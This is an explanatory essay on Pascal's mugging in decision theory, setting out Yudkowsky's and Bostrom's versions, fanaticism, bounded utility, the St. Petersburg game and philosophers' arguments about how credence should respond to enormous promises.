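# Pascal's Mugging and Adversarial Offers: How Decision Theory Answers Promises of Enormous, Unverifiable Value

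## The mugger's offer and why expected value says to accept it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. You cannot check the promise, and you are almost certain it is a lie. Yet the reward may be so large that paying has the higher expected value, which is the sum of each possible gain multiplied by its probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The name alludes to Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician who argued that belief in God is a good bet.

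Most people who hear the story think the victim should keep the wallet. Explaining why is harder, because the argument for paying starts from a decision rule that works well in ordinary life.

### Expected utility

The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The probabilities are the agent's credences, meaning how likely the agent takes each outcome to be. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, illustrate the rule with a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. For someone who values every dollar equally, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so one should bet.

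Even an unlikely outcome can be a good reason to act if the stakes are high enough. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes Kayla, who has a slight cough and skips her mother's birthday because her grandfather will be there and the cough might be COVID-19. It is very probably an allergy, in which case she has disappointed her mother for nothing. Her choice is still sensible, because infecting her grandfather would be so much worse. Pascal's mugging involves the same kind of trade-off, with a far smaller probability and far higher stakes.

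How extreme they can get depends on the utility scale. Utility is unbounded if the scale has no upper limit, which means that for any outcome and any amount you name, some other outcome is better by at least that amount. Every outcome can still have finite utility, just as every whole number is finite although there is no largest one. An unbounded scale is a natural choice for anyone who thinks that each additional happy life adds as much value as the one before. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) uses one such view, totalism, on which the value of a world grows without limit as the total value of the lives in it grows. Wilkinson notes that many rival views also allow outcomes of unbounded value.

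### Yudkowsky's threat

In Yudkowsky's version, a mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless the victim pays. The premise is that our universe is a computer simulation and the mugger has access to the machine outside it. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 = 27. Two arrows repeat it, so 3↑↑3 = 3^(3^3) = 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows, one fewer than in the threat, give a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), that contains 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

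Yudkowsky posed the case as a problem for Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor. It gives each hypothesis a starting probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that generates the hypothesis. Each extra bit halves the probability, but the program's running time and memory use don't affect it. A hypothesis can therefore grow enormously in scale while its description hardly lengthens, because a program that would compute 3↑↑↑↑3 is only a few lines long.

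He grants that "magic powers" is a complicated hypothesis once someone spells it out. If doing so takes a million bits, the hypothesis has a starting probability of about 10^(−301,030), which is a decimal point followed by about 300,000 zeros and then a 1. But 3↑↑↑↑3 is so large that multiplying it by this probability leaves it practically unchanged.

A person would laugh and keep the five dollars. Yudkowsky worried about an AI that actually calculated this way, because a program has no instinct to dismiss the offer unless its designers supply one. Slight differences among the tiny probabilities of vast stakes would determine its choices, and the fate of the actual Earth would barely affect the sum. Yudkowsky had no solution, but he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay.

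### Bostrom's offer

Bostrom replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Pascal in a dark alley and proposes to take his wallet now and bring back double its value tomorrow. Pascal declines, and declines again at ten times the value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal says one in a thousand. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the value, which would be a good bet at that credence. Pascal replies that the wallet holds 10 livres, so his one in a thousand was for getting 100 livres back. He thinks it much less likely that the mugger could produce 20,000.

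The mugger now changes his offer. He claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension" whose magic can deliver any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence that the mugger has such powers is one in a quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁵. His credence that the mugger has them and will also use them to keep any promise, however extravagant, is one in ten quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger names a prize only after hearing this second figure.

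Pascal has already said that his utility is unbounded and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good to him as 1,000. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day, which the mugger calls one unit of utility. A promise of 10¹⁶ extra days would make the exchange exactly fair, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1. The mugger offers a hundred times as many:

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100

By paying, Pascal gains an expected 100 units and loses one, for a surplus of 99. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet. If he could take a new, independent bet with the same odds every second, he would wait about 300 million years, on average, to win one.

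Assuming that Pascal values every day equally simplifies the arithmetic, but the mugger's argument doesn't depend on it. Suppose each extra day mattered less to Pascal, so that his utility rose only with the logarithm (to base ten) of the number of days. The mugger would then have to promise a number of days about 10¹⁸ digits long, which is finite and so still within the powers he claims. As long as Pascal maximises expected utility and his credence stays fixed, only a utility scale with an upper limit can protect him.

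In terms of expected utility, the threat and the offer have the same structure, with a small certain loss weighed against a tiny probability times a huge stake. But turning down the offer from Bostrom's mugger leaves a person no worse off than before, while defying the threat from Yudkowsky's mugger carries a tiny risk of catastrophe. A forum post, *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010), argues that an agent can deal with the threat by committing in advance to ignore blackmail. That commitment doesn't apply to the offer, which is a trade that benefits Pascal by his own estimate.

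### Why the mugger asks first

Let w be the value of the wallet, p the victim's credence that the mugger will deliver, and u the utility of the prize. Paying has the higher expected utility whenever p × u > w, or equivalently u > w/p. The mugger learns p before he chooses u, and he can promise any amount, so he can always name a prize above w/p. If Pascal had given a credence of 10⁻³⁰, a promise of 10³² days would have left him with the same expected surplus of 99 units. Greater scepticism only raises the prize the mugger has to promise. If the victim's credence doesn't change with the size of the promise, it must be zero to rule out every such offer.

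*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story later the same day. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him about a gang of muggers who ask about a victim's utility function and credence, then promise a reward whose utility, multiplied by that credence, is large enough for the victim to accept. At this rate, Arnauld says, Pascal will lose his wallet again tomorrow. Pascal is delighted, since another mugging means another surplus of expected utility. He has applied the rule of maximizing expected utility correctly, so Arnauld will have to show him that either the rule or his inputs are wrong.

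The mugger's method requires Pascal's credence p to stay the same after the mugger announces the payoff u, and that assumption looks open to challenge. In the first half of the dialogue, Pascal responded to the offer of 20,000 livres by lowering his credence. The mugger's claim to magic is meant to block that response. Before hearing a figure, Pascal gives his credence that the mugger has a single mechanism that could produce any amount and is willing to use it. Whether he should revise that credence after hearing the figure is disputed.

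### Fanaticism

The mugging relies on a general thesis about risk that philosophers call fanaticism. In Wilkinson's formulation, for every probability ε > 0 and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v with certainty. V is chosen after ε and v are fixed, just as the mugger names his prize after the probability and the sure good are settled.

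In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call nearly the same thesis "recklessness" and give a short proof of how it follows from ranking options by expected value. If value is unbounded, then for any sure good x and any probability p above zero, some payoff y is more than 1/p times as valuable as x, so p times the value of y is greater than the value of x. The converse also holds, so anyone who ranks options by expected value is committed to fanaticism exactly when value has no upper limit.

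That leaves two ways to avoid the conclusion, which Russell distinguishes. One can deny that anything is so good that a small chance of it is worth a sure sacrifice. Or one can grant that some things are that good but deny that a tiny chance of them is proportionately good. An agent who takes the second approach might maximise the expectation of a utility function that levels off as value keeps rising, or might treat very small probabilities as zero. Both responses have drawbacks, and Wilkinson defends fanaticism with arguments that do not assume expected value theory.

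Russell calls the corresponding thesis about losses negative fanaticism. It says that for any finite loss and any non-zero probability, there is a greater finite loss so bad that it is better to accept the first for certain than to run that risk of the second. Paying five dollars to avoid a minute chance of 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths is an example. The two theses usually go together, though someone could consistently hold only one.

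### Long shots without a mugger, and adversaries with more control

Some long shots involve no mugger. In Wilkinson's main example, Dyson's Wager, you have $2,000 to give away. Spending it on malaria bednets will certainly save one life. Spending it on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future, has a tiny chance of bringing about infinitely many blissful lives or, in a finite variant, a vast number of them. The research has the higher expected value, even if its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰. You might badly misjudge that chance, but nobody has adjusted the prize to exploit your mistake. Russell's Arnauld makes the same distinction between miscreants who promise whatever it takes and donors who do their honest best to estimate how much good they could do.

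Hájek and Jackson show that the same reasoning applies even when nobody makes an offer. There is some probability that a stranger in a stadium, who has never spoken to you, has the mugger's magic powers and would reward you for your wallet. By the same arithmetic, you should walk over and offer it, then do the same with the next stranger. But there is also some probability that the stranger would punish you for this with many days of misery, and once the sum includes both possibilities, it is hard to say whether it favors offering the wallet.

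A mugging, for the purpose of testing a defence, is an offer or threat whose stakes are set by someone who profits if the agent complies. The mugger can raise his promise until it exceeds w/p, and he doesn't need to invoke magic to do it. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a man in a pub asks Pascal for a pint and argues from plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and realistic, if infinitesimal, credences about how everyday actions might affect it. Pascal cannot dismiss these considerations as fantasy, even though the man who selected them gets a drink if Pascal complies.

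Other adversaries control more than the size of a prize, such as which offers come in which order, or the menu, which is the set of options open to the agent at one time. Beckstead and Thomas describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by a tenth of a percent. After 50,000 swaps the ticket promises 10^(50,000) years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and its owner dies that night. No single swap looks like a mugging, so an agent trained to refuse outrageous offers might accept every one.

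### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game, an older puzzle that goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713, produces infinite expected utility from finite prizes. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss n, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, the player wins 2ⁿ units of utility. Every possible outcome therefore adds one unit to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is infinite. An agent who maximises expected utility should pay any finite price to play, although three times in four the player wins no more than four units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that no prize in the game is infinite. The infinity comes from adding up an endless list of prizes, whereas Bostrom's mugger needs only one prize and one multiplication.

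The St. Petersburg game points to a worse problem for Yudkowsky's AI. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), Peter de Blanc, who had discussed the mugging problem with Yudkowsky in 2006, studied an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and whose utility depends on what it perceives. He proved that if this utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of any course of action is either infinite or undefined. If the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined. The proof constructs a sequence of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities can shrink, so the expected-utility sum contains infinitely many terms of at least one, much as in the St. Petersburg game.

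This result does not involve a mugger, but it shows that Pascal got a definite answer because he considered only one exotic hypothesis. An agent of de Blanc's kind considers every computable hypothesis and finds no finite expected utility for either paying or refusing, so it cannot use expected utility to choose between them. De Blanc lists several possible repairs, such as a smaller set of hypotheses, and suggests that the simplest may be a bounded utility function. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), proves for a similar setting that a computable utility function gives finite expectations if and only if it is bounded.

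### How the mugging differs from Pascal's Wager

Pascal's own argument did use an infinite utility. In the usual reconstruction, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Pascal's Wager*, wagering for God brings infinite utility if God exists, and every other outcome has finite utility. Let p be your credence that God exists. If p is above zero, wagering for God has an expected utility of p × ∞ plus a finite amount, which is infinite. Wagering against God has a finite expected utility, so you should wager for God however small p is.

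Many of the standard objections are to that ∞. Half of infinity is still infinity, so, as Hájek and Jackson explain, someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager has the same expected utility as someone who simply wagers. An infinite utility also violates the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that if you prefer salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good to you as the dollar. No such gamble exists when the prize is infinite, because any chance of salvation beats the dollar. Some theorists try to repair the arithmetic. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses infinite numbers that keep their proportions, so a chance p of a prize worth kω, where ω is an infinite number, is worth pkω, which is infinite but less than the sure prize.

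Bostrom's Pascal knows that his Wager has critics and admits to doubts about infinite values, so the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". With a finite reward, half the credence gives half the expected utility, 50 units instead of 100, and tossing a coin over whether to pay is worth half as much as paying. The offer therefore doesn't violate any continuity axiom. Hájek and Jackson observe that the Wager didn't need infinity either. Pascal was addressing a finite number of people, so there is a smallest credence among those with any credence in God, and a finite reward large enough for that person is large enough for the others. The mugger deals with one victim at a time, so he can set the reward for that person alone.

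Finite stakes also weaken a familiar reply to the Wager, that for every god who rewards belief one can imagine another who punishes it. Yudkowsky thought this reply refuted the original Wager, since infinite quantities on both sides are easy to treat as cancelling. Finite quantities cancel only if they are exactly equal. If paying is likelier to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people than to doom them, even by one part in 10¹⁰⁰, the expected benefit still far outweighs the five dollars. A commenter under the post saw no reason to think paying would make the deaths less likely rather than more likely. Another replied that the mugger had said it would, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

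## What it costs to turn down every long shot

The shortest answer to Bostrom's mugger is to reject fanaticism and hold that some chances are too remote to justify giving up a sure good, however large the prize. Many people find this obvious, but philosophers have been slower to accept it because fanaticism follows from principles that are much weaker than the rule of maximising expected utility and hard to give up.

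The main evidence against fanaticism is that it sounds absurd. Wilkinson doubts that this counts for much, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate is 1 in 100 as when it is 1 in a million, and people in another experiment would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the resistance to fanaticism grows stronger with reflection. Barrett calls people who reject fanaticism moderates, and the arguments below are meant to show what moderates have to give up.

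### The continuum argument

Wilkinson compares saving one stranger's life for certain with a 0.999999 chance of saving 10¹⁰ strangers and otherwise saving nobody. The second option seems better because the gain is immense and the added risk is tiny. A 0.999999² chance of saving 10^(10¹⁰) strangers seems better still. After about 37 million such steps, the probability falls to 10⁻¹⁶, which is how likely Pascal thought the mugger was to deliver. If each option is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then the last option is better than saving one person for certain.

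This argument is about how a list of options compares, so it works even if nobody makes trades like the dying person's with the devil. Its two premises are anti-timidity and transitivity. Anti-timidity is the principle that a large enough prize can always make up for a slightly lower probability. Transitivity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

"Slight" needs a fixed meaning here. If each reduction in probability could be smaller than the last, the probability might go from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625 and 0.5625, and never fall below one half. Wilkinson's version of the premise therefore requires a single fraction r, less than one, such that for any prize at any probability p, some larger prize at probability r × p is better. Repeatedly multiplying by r brings the probability as close to zero as you like.

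Beckstead and Thomas turn the argument into a three-way choice. Every theory of the value of uncertain prospects, they show, has at least one of these features:

- **Recklessness**: the theory implies what is essentially fanaticism.
- **Timidity**: however strictly you define "slight", there is a payoff x and a pair of slightly different probabilities, p and a lower one q, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff with probability q.
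- **Non-transitivity**: for some A, B and C, A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, it allows a chain of gambles that starts with any sure payoff and ends with a chance, however small, of a large enough payoff, with each gamble better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the final gamble is better than the sure payoff, which makes the theory reckless.

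Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave non-transitivity aside. Wilkinson thinks the best arguments for it assume that there are several kinds of value, whereas the options here differ only in the number of lives and the chance of getting them. Barrett points out that giving up transitivity would not be enough to escape fanaticism, because some arguments for fanaticism don't use it.

The remaining option, timidity, is also odd. If a 0.1% cut in probability counts as slight, a theory that is timid about years of happy life must hold that, at some point, no number of extra years could justify such a cut. A ceiling on value would explain this, since a payoff near the ceiling leaves little to gain. Beckstead and Thomas find such a ceiling hard to believe for many goods, and even harder for bads, because further years of suffering don't seem to get less bad as they accumulate.

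Wilkinson concedes that one could reasonably accept this drawback, since timidity may be less counterintuitive than fanaticism. Barrett thinks the drawback is small. On Barrett's view, the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no slight reduction seems to make a probability negligible, but enough of them do. Barrett therefore restricts anti-timidity to cases where both probabilities are non-negligible.

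This explains why every step in the chain looks attractive while the last option looks terrible. But it assumes that some positive probabilities are negligible, which a fanatic denies. To settle the dispute, the fanatic needs a reason to believe anti-timidity other than the appeal of each step.

### The argument from a distant planet

Beckstead and Thomas offer such a reason, based on separability, the principle that what happens in places you cannot affect makes no difference to which of your options is better. In *Tiny probabilities of great value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen explains the argument with the example of Kepler-186f, a planet about 500 light years away. The prospects of anyone living there seem irrelevant to a choice between two charities on Earth.

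Suppose one option creates a million happy lives with probability 0.9, and another creates ten happy lives with probability 0.01, in states of the world where the first creates none. The first is plainly better. Suppose also that a distant planet will have ten happy lives in exactly the states where the first option succeeds, and none otherwise. Counting both places, the first option yields 1,000,010 lives with probability 0.9, and the second yields ten lives with probability 0.91. By separability the first is still better, so the larger prize makes up for the 0.01 lower probability. The same construction works for other probabilities, and it yields anti-timidity without relying on how attractive a trade looks.

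A more direct argument, which doesn't need the chain, combines separability with stochastic dominance. Stochastic dominance is the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects this principle must accept one of two strange claims, either that replacing a possible outcome with a better one might not improve an option, or that something matters besides how good and how probable the outcomes are. Many theories that permit risk aversion also satisfy the principle.

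In one example, you can choose between Safe, which gives one happy life for certain, and Risky, which gives four happy lives with probability 0.28 and otherwise none. Whatever you choose, a distant planet will get no lives in the states where Risky would give four. In the other states, it will get one, two or three lives, each with an overall probability of 0.24.

| | Probability 0.28 | Probability 0.24 | Probability 0.24 | Probability 0.24 |
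|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planet | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Safe plus planet | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus planet | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Safe plus the planet and Risky plus the planet are both certain to include at least one life. Risky plus the planet has a 0.76 chance of at least two lives, against 0.72 for Safe plus the planet. The chances are 0.52 and 0.48 for at least three lives, and 0.28 and 0.24 for four. Risky plus the planet dominates because it is more likely to reach each level above one. The two distributions differ only in a probability of 0.04, which is assigned to one life on the Safe side and four on the Risky side. Since the planet's prospects are the same whatever you do, separability then implies that Risky is better than Safe on its own.

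A chance of 0.28 is hardly a long shot, but the example extends. Let Risky give n + 1 lives with probability p, and let the planet get 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n lives, with the remaining probability divided equally among these n outcomes. Risky plus the planet dominates whenever p is greater than each of these equal shares:

p > (1 − p)/n, which simplifies to p > 1/(n + 1)

With n = 3, any p above one quarter is enough. With n = 99, Risky offers 100 lives and p need only exceed 1%. With n = 10¹⁶, a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ is enough. Multiplying every number of lives in the example by 1,000 gives the same result for a sure gain of 1,000 lives, and the same scaling works for any sure gain. The condition on p holds exactly when Risky creates more than one life in expectation. Dominance and separability therefore imply the same verdict as expected value in these cases, though expected value appears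 in neither principle.

The argument assumes that only the number of lives matters, not where people live. Russell shows that it needs only the weaker assumption that a large enough improvement far away can always compensate for a loss nearby, and vice versa.

### Why separability cannot hold everywhere

Russell also found a serious problem with the argument. If value has no upper limit, full separability contradicts stochastic dominance, whether or not fanaticism is true.

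Kosonen's explanation uses two versions of the St. Petersburg game. The first is the standard game, played for happy lives. The second has the same odds but always gives one life fewer, so it is worse by stochastic dominance. Separability, applied first to Earth and then to the planet, implies that playing the first game in both places is better than playing the second in both.

Now suppose the two better games depend on the same dime tosses, and each gives 2ⁿ lives if the dime first lands heads on toss n. The two worse games use those dime tosses plus one toss of a penny. If the penny lands heads, the game on Earth gives one life and the game on the planet gives 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. If it lands tails, the two places swap. Each worse game still has the right odds, with a one-half chance of one life, a one-quarter chance of three, a one-eighth chance of seven, and so on. But together they always give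 2 × 2ⁿ lives, the same total as the two better games. The two pairs must therefore be equally good, which contradicts the fact that the pair of better games must be better.

A fanatic can retreat to a restricted principle, which Russell calls Simple Separability. It applies only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, so it excludes the St. Petersburg game. It is consistent with stochastic dominance and still covers the example with the planet, but the restriction has no obvious motivation. The reason for ignoring the planet was that you cannot affect it, which is true however many possible outcomes its inhabitants face. Russell doesn't claim that the restricted principle is false. But if distant events sometimes matter to what is better here, we should be less confident that they don't matter in the fanatic's examples.

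Barrett draws the stronger conclusion that separability gives fanatics no advantage. Separability does pose a problem for moderates. Suppose a charity will save 1,000 lives for certain, while a research project has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Someone who ignores very small chances of very high values will choose the charity. But if there is already a 1% chance that 10²⁷ lives will exist regardless, funding the research raises the chance of a world that good to very slightly more than 1%. That chance is too large to ignore, so the same person will now choose the research.

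Barrett prefers instead to ignore tiny chances of making an enormous difference, where the difference is whatever your choice adds to the world as it would otherwise have been. The 1% chance then no longer affects the comparison, and the charity is again the better option. But this method sometimes ranks an option above another that stochastically dominates it. Barrett accepts this drawback, and argues that fanatics who want to ignore unaffected places in every case would also have to give up ordinary stochastic dominance.

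So the planet argument doesn't prove fanaticism, since everyone must limit one of its principles somewhere. But if they keep stochastic dominance, fanatics have to abandon separability only in infinite cases, while moderates have to abandon it even in an example with finitely many outcomes. How much this matters depends on whether infinite games are a special source of trouble or a sign that separability was never sound, and Russell leaves that question open.

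### Scale, Egypt and the Indus Valley

One of Wilkinson's other arguments against moderates concerns scale. If one option is at least as good as another, it should remain so when you multiply the value of every outcome by the same positive number. The numbers here measure value itself, so no unit can be worth less than another. The principle would be wrong for dollars, since the thousandth dollar may do you less good than the first.

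Suppose a moderate holds that 1,000 sure lives are at least as good as a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of any prize. The moderate must then also deny that a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of, say, 10²⁰ lives is better than one sure life. If it were better, multiplying the number of lives on each side by 1,000 would make a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10²³ lives better than 1,000 sure lives, which contradicts the moderate's view.

The moderate could instead hold that a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of a prize, however large, is never better than a sure good, however small. Then there must be two probabilities between 10⁻¹⁶ and 1, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than even a trivial good at the higher one. The moderate could therefore have to prefer a trivial good to an astronomical number of lives because of an undetectable difference in probability. Bounded utility leads to the first problem and small-probability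 discounting to the second.

A vague threshold would make the jump less abrupt, as in Barrett's reply to the continuum argument. Fanatics also have a jump, between a probability of zero and any probability above it. Wilkinson answers that impossible and possible differ in kind, while the moderate's jump is between two probabilities that differ only in degree.

The Egyptology objection comes from population ethics, where philosophers used it against the view that we should maximise average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives affect the average. Wilkinson observes that the same objection can apply to a moderate. If the utility of the world's total value has a ceiling, past happiness affects how close the world is to it, and therefore which option is better today.

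A moderate might therefore insist on what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same known outcome to both options never changes their ranking. Uncertainty about the past is still a problem for this view. For any given level of total value, a small sure good lifts the world above it only if the rest of history has left the world just below. A long shot with a vast prize can do so from almost anywhere below, but only if it succeeds, which is unlikely. If your uncertainty about history is spread widely enough, the long shot is more likely to lift the world above any given level, and so stochastically dominates the sure good.

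Wilkinson's example of such a spread is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink much more slowly than the normal curve's. If a moderate's doubts about ancient Egypt follow a Cauchy distribution of width v/ε or more, the moderate must choose a long shot with probability ε over a sure good of value v, even if they would normally choose the sure good.

In this example the history is probabilistically independent of the choice, whereas the distant planet's fortunes were tied to Risky's success. This difference helps the fanatic because, as Kosonen notes, separability limited to independent prospects is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. Barrett replies that real prospects are seldom fully independent, because the fate of distant people and the results of our choices both depend on things we are unsure of, such as fundamental physics and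 human nature.

Wilkinson's last argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than about Egypt. Suppose that years of research could reveal exactly how much value its civilisation contained. A moderate who accepts Background Independence knows that, whatever the research finds, they will then judge the long shot no better than the sure good. But before the research, they must judge the long shot better, by stochastic dominance. Wilkinson thinks it irrational to hold a judgement that you know you would drop whatever you learned.

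But Russell shows that fanatics also have preferences they know they will reverse, whatever they learn. To a fanatic, a St. Petersburg game is better than any finite number of lives. If there are two independent games and one gives an extra life in every outcome, that one is better by stochastic dominance. Once it is played, however, it has given some finite number of lives, and whatever that number is, the fanatic would rather have the other game, still unplayed. The rule that Wilkinson's argument needs, together with stochastic dominance, therefore implies that fanaticism is false. Barrett adds that this pattern exposes fanatics to money pumps, just as moderates are exposed to them by discounting small probabilities.

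A weaker rule, the sure-thing principle, still supports an argument for fanaticism. Russell's version covers only questions with finitely many possible answers, so the St. Petersburg case doesn't violate it. Russell proves that this principle, Background Independence and a few further assumptions imply at least one of positive and negative fanaticism. A simple utility function illustrates the difficulty of avoiding both. Let the utility of n happy lives be −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards zero without reaching it. Adding the same number of past lives to every outcome multiplies all expected utilities by the same positive factor, so the number of past lives in Egypt doesn't affect how the options rank.

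Starting from no lives, an agent with this utility function would choose one sure life over a 49% chance of any number of lives, so it would refuse a mugger who promises happy lives. But if negative values of n represent unhappy lives, utility falls without limit as n decreases. At n = −10 it is −1,024. The agent would accept a sure loss to avoid a minute chance of a large enough disaster, so Yudkowsky's mugger could exploit it with a threat.

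### An argument from each person's chances

A more recent argument, from Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism*, doesn't involve distant places. A volcano threatens two islands, and only one rescue boat is nearby. The captain can certainly reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but there is only a one-in-three chance that the sea around it is calm enough to cross. Which island should the captain go to?

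Kowalczyk first supposes that the captain has a list of the five people but doesn't know who is on which island. Each person has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, and so a 3/15 chance of rescue if the boat goes there. Each has a 4/5 chance of being on the large island, and so a 4/5 × 1/3 = 4/15 chance of rescue if the boat goes there. The large island is the better choice because it gives everyone a better chance of survival. Learning who is on which island shouldn't change this, because the same number of people survive in each state of the sea and it doesn't matter who they are.

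Suppose there are n people on the small island and m on the large one, and the boat has a probability p of reaching the large one. Everyone has a better chance of rescue if the boat heads for the large island whenever p × m > n. For any p above zero, this condition holds if m is large enough, so the policy is a form of fanaticism about rescues.

The argument is awkward for people who discount small probabilities. Each islander prefers a greater chance of survival to a lesser one, which even someone who discounts small probabilities can accept. No islander has to weigh a tiny chance of a huge benefit against a sure smaller one. To resist the conclusion, a moderate has to discount the captain's chance of saving a vast population, even though that makes every person less likely to survive.

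Infinite cases raise a problem here too. Kowalczyk describes two ways of saving people in an infinite row. Both save one person with probability 1/3, two people with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on. The first always starts from the front of the row, while the second saves people further along, so everyone has a better chance of being saved under the first. The first is therefore better for each person, but the two are equally good if only the numbers matter. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" has no determinate meaning in such cases, and that different ways of making it precise would all agree on finite rescues. This might preserve the argument, but Kowalczyk offers it only as a sketch and acknowledges the worry that it would turn some ethical disputes into disputes about words.

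### Stipulated probabilities and the mugger's promise

All these arguments use stipulated probabilities, such as Risky's 0.28 chance of success and the one-in-three chance of a calm sea. Real estimates are less exact, and Kowalczyk shows how much that can matter. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 lives in expectation, which is better than saving one person for certain. But if the expert's figure could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25, so even a convinced fanatic could still doubt whether this donation is worthwhile.

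Kowalczyk specifies that the figure comes from an expert rather than "an eloquent mugger". Fanaticism is a claim about what happens when the prize grows while its probability stays fixed. Bostrom's Pascal faced that situation only because he kept his credence at 10⁻¹⁶ after hearing the offer of 10¹⁸ days. Had the offer lowered his credence to 10⁻²⁰, he would have been trading a wallet worth one happy day for an expected hundredth of a day, and he could have refused without giving up fanaticism. Whether he should have lowered his credence depends on what a promise of that size is evidence for.

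## Making the probability fall as the promise grows

Bostrom's Pascal began a defence when he lowered his credence in response to the mugger's offer of 20,000 livres. If credence falls fast enough as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. An agent with unbounded utility could then keep the wallet and still maximise expected utility. But the agent needs to know how fast credence must fall, and needs a reason to think it falls that fast.

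### How fast the credence must fall

Suppose the mugger promises a prize with utility V, and let p(V) be the victim's credence, after hearing the promise, that the mugger will deliver it. The victim then pays if p(V) × V > w, where w is again the value of the wallet. The mugger will therefore look for a V that makes p(V) × V as large as possible. If this product can grow without limit, then for any wallet there is a promise large enough to win it. If the product never exceeds some number B, no promise can win a wallet worth B or more.

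Two victims each have a wallet worth 1, and both believe larger promises less. One gives a promise of V a credence of 10⁻⁴/V, and the other gives it 10⁻⁴/√V.

| Promise V | Expected prize if p(V) = 10⁻⁴/V | Expected prize if p(V) = 10⁻⁴/√V |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁴ | 100 |

Every promise has an expected value of 10⁻⁴ to the first victim, who should therefore refuse to pay. The second victim should pay for any promise above 10⁸. At 10¹² this victim's credence is only one in ten billion, but the prize has grown faster than the credence has shrunk. A commenter under Yudkowsky's original post made the same point about the threat, arguing that even a 1/√(3↑↑↑3) probability that the mugger is telling the truth is far too high to ignore it.

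### What a large promise is evidence for

Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply to Bostrom, describes a game in which one player names a number n, a second player names a number m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. The second player can always win by naming a larger number. Pascal goes first when he states his credence before hearing the prize. Baumann thinks it "extremely implausible" that this credence is independent of the prize, as the writer Gwern Branwen reports in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. A mugger is surely less likely to pay out 1,000 units than 10.

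*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the probability does not always fall as the promise grows. The mugger would use the same magic to produce any prize, so Pascal can learn little from the size of the promise about whether the mugger can deliver it.

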